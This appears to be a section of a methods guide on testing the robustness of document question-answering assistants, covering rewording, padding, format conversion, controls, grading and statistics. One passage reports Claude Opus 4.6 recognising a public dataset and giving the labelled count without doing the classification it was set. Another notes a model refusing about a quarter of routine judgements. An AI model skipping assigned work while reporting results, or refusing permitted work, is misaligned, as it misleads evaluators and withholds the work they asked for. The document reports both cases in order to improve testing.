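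An invariance test needs no gold answers, so a company can run one on real questions that nobody has labelled. But it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a failure. Like any consistency score, it also passes an assistant that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Rewording the question

To build a reworded question, the tester first marks the evidence and writes down the gold answer, then changes one property of the wording, such as the spelling, the formality or the main verb. The party, the document, the thing asked for and any conditions must stay the same. For example, "How much warning must the tenant give before leaving?" keeps all of them, but "How much warning must I give?" works only if the assistant knows that the user is the tenant.

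The last step is to check the gold answer. Someone who has seen neither the original question nor the gold answer should answer the new question from the document. This is safer than asking whether the two questions mean the same thing, because a checker who sees both may read the meaning of the first into the second.

One experiment in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* gives an idea of what careless rewording can do. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B paraphrase HotpotQA questions under two conditions. In one, its instructions included the gold answer and required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer. In the other, it saw only the question. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B then answered them all, using retrieved passages:

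| Questions | Exact match | F1 | Gold answer appears anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Paraphrases written with the gold answer | 36.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Paraphrases written without it | 27.4% | 36.1% | 35.4% |

A tester who used only the last set would report that the model lost a quarter of its exact-match accuracy when questions were reworded, but the other set shows almost no loss. In the paper's example, the question "What nationality was Person X?" has the answer "American". Without being shown the answer, the paraphrasing model rewrote the question as "What was the ethnic background of Person X?", for which a different answer could well be correct.

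The researchers conclude that many of the paraphrases had drifted in meaning. They inferred this from the fall in accuracy and didn't count the drifted questions, so other causes may have contributed. Some paraphrases may have been valid but harder. A writer who knows the answer may also hint at it without stating it, although the researchers saw no paraphrase that contained the gold answer. The nationality example makes drift the most likely main cause, but having people answer a sample from each set would have shown how much of the loss drift explains.

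For questions with long answers, the researchers left the gold answer out of the instructions. They say that drift does not arise with these questions, but give no comparison to support this. Drift may be harder to notice when a question has many acceptable answers.

Automatic similarity scores are a weak safeguard against changing the answer. For one type of rewrite, Jang and colleagues instructed the model to keep the embedding similarity to the original above 0.7. "What notice must the landlord give?" would probably pass that threshold easily against the tenant's question, even though the answer changes to three months.

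### Human and machine writers

Jang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to change style, sentence type and grammar, and a program to add spelling errors. Two of the researchers then checked 100 sampled variants; one accepted 96 and the other 98. If 4% of variants are invalid, a 500-question test contains about 20 invalid ones, which could lower accuracy by up to four points. That is more than any of the fluent machine rewrites reduced QwQ-32B's accuracy with keyword search on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Because the sample is small, four failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 10%.

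The study's volunteers wrote shorter rewrites than the machine did and left out more cues. A language model also assigned lower probabilities to the words in the volunteers' rewrites. Using machine rewrites alone would therefore miss some of the ways people write. But shortening a question can also change its meaning, as happened with the question about two film directors. The researchers describe checking only the machine rewrites by hand, so the error rate among the human ones is less certain. They also warn against treating the volunteers' rewrites as users' first attempts at a question.

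A model may also have an advantage on paraphrases it wrote itself, since they use wording to which it assigns high probability. In the consistency study, a Llama model wrote the paraphrases, and another Llama model and a Qwen model answered them, which allows a rough check. With paraphrases in place of the original questions, exact match averaged over four datasets fell by 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5 3B, so the Llama model gained nothing from the shared family. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in size, each dataset seems to have had only about 100 questions, and neither model answered its own paraphrases. Using a writer from a different developer, or several writers, avoids the problem with little extra work.

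### Padding the file

To test the effect of length, the tester should start with the complete lease and add material around it, keeping the question and the evidence the same. Cutting a short extract out of a long file can remove part of the evidence, which is a risk in Dhara and Sheth's test. The padded input has to fit in the context window. Otherwise the software may remove clause 14.2, and the test would measure truncation instead of the effect of length.

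The choice of padding determines what the result means:

| Padding | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Length and distance | Software deletes it before the model receives it |
| Unrelated text, such as a building survey | Length, distance and content to ignore | A stray sentence bears on the question |
| Related documents, such as other leases | All of these, plus distractors | Another document also answers the question |

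If the padded inputs have the same number of tokens, the difference between the whitespace and unrelated-text results estimates the harm from having content to ignore, and the difference between the unrelated-text and related-text results estimates the harm from resemblance. Whitespace is mainly useful when the tester controls the model's exact input, as Du and colleagues did with Llama. In a finished product, the parser may remove 200 blank pages, in which case the assistant would pass without having processed a long input.

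Lengthening the input with related documents is closest to ordinary use but needs the most checking. Once the file contains leases for three flats, "What notice must the tenant give?" may have three correct answers. The tester has to ask about the tenant of flat 2B, and use the same wording in the short condition, or the comparison changes both length and wording. The other leases should have notice periods different from flat 2B's two months, so that the tester can recognise an answer taken from the wrong lease.

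The tester can catch obvious duplicates by searching the padding for the gold answer. They can also ask the assistant the question with only the padding as input, in which case the correct response is that the documents don't contain the answer. If the assistant gives a specific answer, a person should check whether the assistant made it up or the padding contains an answer the tester overlooked.

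The lease also needs to appear sometimes before the padding and sometimes after it. When Jia and Liang trained a model on paragraphs with their adversarial sentences added at the end, its F1 on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentences to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, and the trained model scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for the untrained one. The trained model seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A company that keeps repairing its assistant against one fixed test could see a similar improvement that mostly disappears when the test changes.

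### Converting one file several ways

A format test should begin with a single source file. The tester can take a Word version of the lease, export it as a PDF with a text layer, scan a printout, and lay out the text in two columns. If the tester instead compared one landlord's lease in Word with a scan of another landlord's lease, the wording of the clauses and the difficulty of the questions would also differ.

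The way to check the gold answer depends on which step is being tested. When the test covers the whole process from file to answer, a person opens each version and answers the question from the visible page. If clause 14.2 is legible on the page but the parser drops it, the variant is valid and the assistant has failed. The variant is invalid if the scan is so poor that nobody can tell "two" from "ten", because the tester has then removed the answer.

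A test of how a model reads different serializations gives the model the text directly, so the text itself must contain the answer. A program can confirm that every cell of the rent schedule keeps its value, row and column in the Markdown, HTML and JSON versions. A JSON version that had lost one year's rents would fail this check, and the model should not be blamed for failing to report a figure it was never given.

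Conversion also has side effects. The two-column layout changes the page numbers, so questions should refer to clauses, not pages. HTML takes more tokens than Markdown, so any difference in results on large tables may be partly due to length. The tester can pad the Markdown version to the same length, or at least report both token counts.

### Controls that must change the answer

All the tests so far would pass an assistant that answers "two months" to everything, so a tester also needs controls with a different gold answer:

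| Change | New gold answer | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks about the landlord | Three months | Ignoring the question |
| Clause 14.2 says "ten weeks" | Ten weeks | Answering from memory or habit |
| Clause 14.2 says the tenant need not give any notice | No notice | Overlooking a negation |
| The tester deletes clause 14.2 | The lease doesn't say | Fabrication |

Changes meant to alter the answer need as much care as those meant to preserve it. "The tenant need not give two months' notice" would be a bad control because it could mean no notice or a shorter period. Deleting clause 14.2 works only if the tenant's notice period doesn't appear elsewhere in the lease, such as in a summary on the first page.

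Such controls are necessary even for models with good benchmark results. The BERT model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, but it failed on 67.5% of questions that asked, for example, who is a writer after stating that Aaron is not a writer and Rebecca is. When the negation was in the question ("Who is not an actor?"), it failed every time. Current models should do far better on such simple sentences, but a negated clause deep in a long contract is harder.

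Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if it reacts to changes that don't matter and overstable if it ignores changes that do. The same model can be both, as BERT was in another CheckList experiment, where it judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Swapping a pair of letters changed its answer 18.2% of the time, and when the researchers changed a person's name in only one of the questions, BERT failed to tell the questions apart 35.1% of the time.

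SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph does not answer. These serve as missing-fact controls. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reported no known dataset that combined changes that alter the meaning with changes that preserve it. A test of a document assistant needs both kinds of change under the same conditions, because an assistant may start declining to answer only when the file is long.

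### Testing wording, length and format together

Changing one thing at a time can miss failures that need two or three changes at once. A factorial design tests every combination. With two wordings, two lengths and two formats, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, and every question appears in all eight. These accuracies are invented:

| | Lease alone, Word | Lease alone, scan | With survey, Word | With survey, scan |
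|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 95% | 93% | 91% | 88% |
| Reworded | 94% | 91% | 78% | 64% |

From a baseline of 95%, rewording alone lowers accuracy by 1 point, scanning alone by 2 and the survey alone by 4. A tester who added up these losses would expect 88% accuracy with all three changes, but the actual figure is 64%. Rewording lowers accuracy by 1 point in the short Word file and 13 in the long one. This 12-point difference is the interaction between wording and length, the amount by which one effect depends on the other. In the scans, the same interaction is 22 points, because rewording lowers accuracy by 2 points in the short scan and 24 in the long one. When a tenant asks a casual question about a long scanned file, the assistant is therefore much less accurate than any of the single tests would suggest.

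This design is expensive. With 200 questions, it needs 1,600 answers per run, or 4,800 over three runs. The lease is about 20,000 tokens alone and 170,000 with the survey. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, one run would cost $1,520 and three runs $4,560, before any controls. The files that include the survey account for almost 90% of this.

Interactions also need more questions than simple effects, because they combine the chance errors of more conditions. If accuracy is around 80% and the answers vary independently, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) with 200 questions is about 4 points for a simple difference between two conditions. It is nearly 6 points for the interaction of wording and length, and 8 points for the difference between that interaction in Word files and in scans. The invented difference of 10 points could easily be chance. Reducing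 the standard error of that difference to 4 points would take 800 questions, or 6,400 answers per run. Using the same questions in every condition usually reduces the standard error, because differences in their difficulty cancel out.

A tester could cut the eight conditions to four by keeping only those with no changes or exactly two. In the invented data, this design would estimate the average loss from rewording at 7 points, compared with 10 over all eight conditions, because it can't separate the effect of wording from the interaction between length and format. Dropping a factor that matters less to the product's users is usually a better way to reduce the number of conditions.

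### Questions that the model has seen before

A model may have been trained on public test data, which lets it answer without using the document. In Ehrlich and Blackman's counting task, Claude Opus 4.6, working inside Claude Code, recognized the list of 3,182 questions as a public dataset. It reported that every question matched the labelled original and gave 521 as the exact count, without doing the classification the task was meant to test.

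The researchers attribute this to memory. The model could also have produced the same report after finding a copy of the data with its tools, so a tester should restrict web access as well as choose unfamiliar data.

They excluded such tasks by looking for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, so they could have missed recognition it didn't write down.

Contamination can distort a robustness test in either direction. If a model can answer a question from its training data, it will stay correct however long or badly converted the file is, and will look more robust than it is. If it can do this only for the question's original wording, a paraphrase will lower its score and make it look more fragile than it is, even though it uses the document equally well for both wordings.

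Asking each question without the document shows which ones a model can answer from memory or by a lucky guess. Changing the facts, as in the control with ten weeks' notice, also helps because a remembered answer is then wrong. Ehrlich and Blackman recommend generating new texts and tasks for each test, which also allows inputs of any length. Roig's test already does something similar by generating documents from a database. However, documents built from templates are less realistic because they are more uniform than a real folder of leases.

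### Products whose parser and retriever are hidden

Users of a commercial assistant usually can't inspect the extracted text or the retrieved passages, but they can test how its answers change with the input. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon this way. Microsoft's team then spent about five hours with the method and found many faults that its extensive testing had missed.

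A few extra runs can suggest which hidden step failed. The tester asks the same question under three conditions:

- with the text of clause 14.2 pasted into the message
- with a one-page file containing only that clause
- with the complete file

If the assistant answers correctly from the pasted text but not from the one-page file, extraction is the likely cause. If it fails only on the complete file, the cause is more likely to be retrieval, length or a layout problem elsewhere in the file. If it fails on the pasted text, that suggests a problem with the model or the wording of the question. The tester can also put a different code word in the body, in a footer and inside a picture, and ask the assistant for each one. If it finds only the word in the body, the product is probably losing footers and pictures.

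Hidden state is harder to control. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search assistant for geographic research. The assistant rewrites questions that seem to depend on the recent conversation, and its index changes whenever users submit or revise material. If a tester asked the original question and then the reworded one in the same conversation, the first could influence how the assistant interprets the second.

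Each question needs a new session, with any memory feature switched off and earlier uploads removed. File names should be neutral, because a name like "lease_without_clause_14.pdf" reveals which file is the control. The tester should mix originals and variants in random order. If all the originals run on Monday and all the variants on Friday, an update to the system on Wednesday will look like an effect of the wording. Repeating some of the originals at the end can reveal such a change.

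Testers should submit files the same way users do, because a company's website and its API can process the same PDF differently. The test files should also be as long as the ones users upload, because some failures, such as those of Gemini's web chat on altered PDFs, appear only in long files.

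## Grading answers and calculating robustness

A robustness test produces a table that marks the answer to each question right or wrong in each wording, length or format. Testers can calculate very different scores from the same table. Marking errors can also make a steady assistant look unstable.

### Five measures

Suppose a test has N questions, each in its original form and in K variants. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the answer to question i in version j is right and 0 if it is wrong, with j = 0 for the original. A(j), the accuracy of version j, is the average of c(i, j) over all N questions. These are the common measures:

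```
Mean accuracy change     average of A(1) to A(K), minus A(0)
Spread                   square root of the average of (A(j) − mean A)²
Flip rate                share of the N × K pairs where c(i, j) differs from c(i, 0)
Right in every version   share of questions where c(i, j) = 1 for every j
Worst of k               share of questions where c(i, j) = 0 for at least one of k variants
```

In this invented example, an assistant answers four questions about the lease, each in four wordings:

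| Question | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's notice | wrong | right | right | right |
| Rent | right | wrong | right | right |
| Deposit | right | right | wrong | right |
| Pets | right | right | right | wrong |

Accuracy is 75% in every column, so the mean accuracy change and the spread are both zero. But half of the 12 comparisons with the original are flips. The assistant gets three of the four questions wrong in at least one variant, and all four wrong in at least one version when the original is included. Reporting only the averages would make the assistant look perfectly robust.

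### A two-point drop and 22 flips

In a larger invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions. It gets 80 right in the original wording and 78 right after rewording:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong originally | 10 | 10 |

The mean accuracy change is −2 points, and the flip rate is 22%. To check whether the drop could be chance, a tester can use an exact paired test known as McNemar's test. If rewording had no overall effect on accuracy, a flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss, so the p-value for a split of 12 to 10 is:

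```
p = 2 × (probability of 12 or more heads in 22 tosses) = 0.83
```

The drop is therefore well within what chance could produce. The 78 questions that didn't flip don't affect the p-value. If 12 answers had flipped to wrong and only 2 to right, p would have been 0.013.

A p-value of 0.83 doesn't show that rewording is harmless. The standard error of the change is about 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 11 points to a gain of 7. To claim that rewording does no serious harm, a tester should choose a margin beforehand and check that the whole interval falls within it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, used a margin of 5% of the scale to compare temperature settings. With the same 2-point drop and flip rate, the lease test would need about 940 questions to keep the interval within a 5-point margin.

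### Flips that happen without any change

McNemar's test compares how many answers flip from right to wrong with how many flip from wrong to right, so it can't show whether 22 flips in 100 answers is a lot. To judge that, the tester needs to know how many answers flip when the identical input is rerun. If 18% do, rewording adds only about 4 percentage points.

Those 4 points can still represent a noticeable effect. Let p be the chance of a right answer to a question in its original wording, and q the chance after rewording. The expected flip rates for that question are:

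```
Original against reworded    p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
Original against its rerun   2p(1 − p)
Reworded against its rerun   2q(1 − q)
```

Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the first line leaves (p − q)². An excess of 4 points (0.04) therefore means the chance of a right answer typically changes by 0.2, such as from 90% to 70% on one question and from 50% to 70% on another. The formula works only if the tester reruns both wordings, since rewording can change how noisy the answers are.

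Noise can also hide sensitivity to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave LLM judges the same items under two differently worded instructions and reran both. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the accuracy of statements through Anthropic's API, its verdicts matched on 100% of reruns and 95.6% of rewordings, a gap of 4.4 points. Inside an agent harness, software that runs the model as part of a larger tool, the gap shrank to 1 point even though both figures were lower, at 91.0% and 90.0%.

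The researchers don't interpret a gap if rerun agreement is below 90%. They chose that cut-off after a pilot in which noise hid the effect. The invented assistant's 82% agreement is below that cut-off. Its 4-point excess is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 ± 11 points if the errors in the two flip rates are independent.

In some systems, rewording a prompt changes the output more than rerunning it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score progress on a task from images. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction and 0.09 across repeated calls. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked assistants with web search to recommend products. The recommended brands overlapped by 50% to 61%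 between reruns of the same question, but by only 29% between rewordings such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customers).

The product study is closer to document question-answering because its assistants searched for sources. But many recommendations can be acceptable, so a changed list isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, also measured the rerun baseline on a separate set of questions, which may explain some of the gap.

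The same reasoning applies to changes other than wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. Both figures count any change of answer, including from one wrong option to another. Likewise, if 14% of answers change when a lease is reformatted into two columns, a tester should check how many change after a trivial edit to the file.

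Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap test to compare two flip rates measured on the same questions. A program draws 1,000 samples of questions from the original set, allowing repeats within each sample, and calculates both flip rates on each one. The p-value is the share of samples in which the change under test causes no more flips than the baseline.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the noise

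*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why the same input sometimes gives different outputs even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

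Services process several users' requests in batches, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on the batch's shape. The resulting differences are tiny, but if "two" and "three" are almost equally probable in an answer about the notice period, the other requests in the batch can determine which one the tenant gets.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these effects hardly change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Flips at temperature 0 should therefore occur mostly on questions where the model was already unsure. Estimates of the effect on accuracy range from a few points in *M-GATE* to double-digit percentages in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), and both cite work by Atil and colleagues. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0 at all.

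Results can also depend on the servers that run the model. In Roig's tests at temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6.4% of the unanswerable questions on Nvidia servers and 14.4% on AMD servers. Roig suspects that the servers were running different versions of the software that hosts the model. For seven other models, overall accuracy differed by less than one point between the two kinds of server. A provider can also replace a model without changing its name.

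Special software can produce identical outputs regardless of what else is in the batch. This reduces the rerun baseline to zero, but the near ties remain, and an extra space in the question might change how one is resolved. A better baseline for such a system is the effect of a trivial edit. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence or making a paraphrase that changes as many tokens as the edit under test.

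### More variants, more failures

If each variant of a question has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of five fails is:

```
1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%
```

With ten variants it is 65%. A worst-of-k score therefore means little unless k is reported, and scores from studies with different values of k aren't directly comparable.

Real failures aren't independent, because some questions are harder than others. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. The other models answered general-knowledge questions without documents. Of the questions in SimpleQuestions that GPT-5 originally answered correctly, it failed on 9.8% when they were paraphrased once and on 25.3% under at least one of five paraphrases. The second figure is about halfway between the 40% expected if failures were independent and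 the 9.8% expected if GPT-5 failed on the same questions every time.

The researchers switched off random sampling in the answering models and attribute every failure to the paraphrase, but some failures may have other causes because answers can flip between identical runs even at temperature 0. Testing only questions that the model first got right makes the problem worse, because random flips can then only turn right answers into wrong ones. In the invented example, suppose the 18 flips on identical reruns are 9 in each direction. A test restricted to the 80 questions originally answered correctly would report a failure rate of 11% (9 out of 80) without any rewording.

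A variant is faulty if its correct answer differs from that of the original question. If 4% of variants are faulty, 18% of questions will have at least one faulty variant among five. A tester who reports the worst of five results therefore needs to check the variants more carefully than one who reports an average.

The share of questions that are right in every version can reveal an improvement that the average understates. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases, then tested it with up to eight paraphrases of each question written by another model, DeepSeek-V3. These are the results on SimpleQuestions:

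| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Right for every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Right for at least one paraphrase | 42.0% | 36.0% |

Average accuracy rose by less than 5 points, but the share of questions the model answered correctly for every paraphrase more than tripled. The share it answered correctly for at least one paraphrase fell, so there were fewer questions that it answered correctly for some paraphrases and incorrectly for others.

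### Marking rules that create flips

The grading method can also cause a flip. With exact match, this happens if the assistant answers "two months" to one wording of a question and "2 months" to another. F1 can drop for the same reason. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "fifty years" scores 0.5 against the gold answer "50 years".

Hua and colleagues tested whether the grading method explains much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 instruction templates for each. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without using any written answer. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, on the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an LLM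 judge compared the written answers with the gold answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

Model rankings also became steadier. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. The researchers conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method.

Fixed rules can work as well as the judge if they recognize equivalent answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave results about as stable as the judge's. A rule for the lease could convert "two months" and "2 months" to the same number and unit. It should reject "60 days", because two months can be longer.

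One figure in the paper must be wrong. It gives Gemma-2's accuracy under the LLM judge a range of 0.17 across the templates, which is impossible with a standard deviation of 0.005. The deviation for 12 values with that range is smallest when one value is at each end and the other ten are exactly in the middle:

```
square root of (2 × 0.085² / 12) = 0.035
```

That is seven times the stated deviation. The range was probably 0.017, which would fit that deviation. A second table in the paper gives deviations of 0.0046 and 0.0048 with two judges, so the small deviation is probably correct.

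### Stable averages and unstable answers

The paper's human grading shows that individual answers were less stable than the averages. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under every template. The share was 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. NarrativeQA asks about long stories and is the closest of the six to document question-answering.

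Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but about a third of the NarrativeQA questions changed between right and wrong at least once. The average can stay steady despite these changes. If each template had an independent 3.4% chance of changing a question's usual mark, about 34% of questions would change under at least one of 12 templates, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

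Inconsistent marking may account for part of the 34% that changed, since the students agreed with one another less on NarrativeQA than on the other benchmarks. Some answers might also have changed on identical reruns. With only 50 questions, the 95% interval for the 66% is about 52% to 78%.

The paper gives good evidence that poor marking rules exaggerate changes in average scores and rankings. It doesn't show that someone who asks one question will get the same answer however they phrase it. The templates also change only the instructions around the question (such as "Read the excerpt. Answer the question. Keep it short."), not the wording of the question itself.

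### How steady an LLM judge is

An LLM judge also responds to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, using instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The table shows how much less often the judges agreed with themselves across wordings than on reruns:

| The judge decides | Possible verdicts | Loss of agreement |
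|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

Merging the five coherence scores into two, high and low, reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A tester who needs consistent grades should therefore ask for a grade of right or wrong instead of a score from 1 to 5.

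This is a rebuilt version of the benchmark. The researchers withdrew the first after reviewers found serious faults, including pairs in which the correct option always came first. They disclose these faults, but no independent person or model has checked that both instructions in each new pair require the same judgement. The study also includes no OpenAI models as judges.

The two papers are compatible. Hua and colleagues show that a judge can remove large errors caused by rigid marking, and Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the judge adds smaller errors of its own. Marking against a gold answer is probably easier than the four tasks in JudgeSense, which give the judge no correct answer to compare with. Even so, agreement between people and the judge in Hua and colleagues' study was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for all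 the benchmarks together. The choice of judge also affected one result on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation of Gemini's accuracy across templates was 0.005 with a GPT judge and 0.020 with a Gemini judge.

If a judge marks 3% of answers wrongly at random, about 6% of questions will appear to flip between correct and incorrect even when the assistant's answers are equally good. Testers can limit these false flips by using the same judge and instructions throughout, hiding which version each answer belongs to, and marking identical answers to the same question only once. They can also rerun the judge on the same answers to measure how much its marks vary. People should also check a sample of the results, including some questions that didn't flip, because a marking error can hide a real flip.

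*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked at six features of the wording of judge prompts, including length, choice of verb and the role given to the judge. None predicted agreement between judges better than chance, so testers should try several wordings on answers that people have already marked.

### Questions from the same document

The calculations so far treat every question as independent. Questions about the same file usually aren't, because if the parser drops a page, every question about that page fails. A common formula for the effective number of questions is:

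```
effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

Here n is the total number of questions, m is the number per document, and r is the correlation between results for two questions about the same document. With 100 questions about five leases and r = 0.2, the effective number of questions is 21. With two questions about each of 50 leases, it is 83. Adding documents is therefore usually better than adding questions about existing documents.

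The tester can get a realistic interval by bootstrapping whole documents. Each time the program draws a lease, it includes all of that lease's questions and variants. Jack and colleagues did this with groups of related prompts. The method needs a reasonable number of documents, and five is too few.

In JudgeSense, grouping the judges by the company that trained them mattered much more than grouping the items by topic. The 250 relevance items came from 50 topics, but resampling whole topics hardly changed the interval. The loss of agreement was convincingly larger than 2 points on all four tasks when the judges were treated as independent, but only on coherence and factual accuracy when they were grouped by company.

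### Many comparisons and easy questions

An evaluation with five rewordings and four file formats has 20 combinations. If none has a real effect and the significance tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 64%. A tester who reports only that combination would be presenting a chance result as a weakness.

Holm's method limits the probability of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, then counts the largest one that passes and all smaller ones as significant. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only 0.01 is significant under Holm's method, while all three are under Benjamini–Hochberg.

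Holm's method suits a few main claims, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for weak spots that the tester will retest. Choosing the main comparison in advance, as Zhao and colleagues did for their labels, reduces the number of tests that need correcting. When Yang and colleagues reexamined a medical study against a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a threshold of 0.05.

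A test with few questions can miss a real effect. In JudgeSense, 36 of the 87 results that the researchers considered interpretable were smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. The researchers rightly treat these 36 as uninformative, and similar results shouldn't count as evidence that a document assistant is robust.

Easy questions can also hide differences between assistants. If two assistants score 99% and 100% in both wordings, the test can't show which would cope better with a hard contract. This ceiling effect also makes percentage points misleading. A fall from 98% to 95% and one from 60% to 57% are both 3 points, but the first multiplies the number of wrong answers by 2.5, while the second raises it by less than a tenth. Very hard questions cause the opposite problem, because an assistant that is nearly always wrong has few right answers to lose.

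### What a report has to state

A report that gives a robustness score has to include the formula and its denominator, because several measures could reasonably be called robustness. In the invented test with 100 questions, 80 answers were right with the original wording and 78 with the new wording. A company could use these results to claim that its assistant is "98% robust to rewording", because 78 is 97.5% of 80. But only 85% of the answers that were right originally stayed right, 78% of all questions kept the same mark, and 68% of all questions were answered correctly in both wordings.

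For a reader to interpret the number, the report also has to state:

- **Test material:** the number of questions, documents and variants per question, and how the tester checked that the gold answer stayed the same.
- **Paired results:** the original accuracy and the number of flips in each direction.
- **Rerun baseline:** how often answers flip on identical input, for the original and for the variants.
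- **Marking:** the rule or the judge's model and instructions, and how often the marks agree with people's.
- **Missing answers:** how the score treats refusals and unreadable output. Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the relevance judgements in JudgeSense. If a tester drops such cases, an assistant that declines a reworded question leaves no trace in the score.
- **System:** the model version, settings and date, and whether the tester used the website or the API.
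- **Uncertainty:** an interval that allows for questions about the same document, and the number of comparisons the tester made, including those the report leaves out.

Readers also need to know how a combined score is weighted. The ATLAS average, for example, depends mostly on the longest inputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues publish the individual marks, which lets readers calculate whichever measure suits their use.
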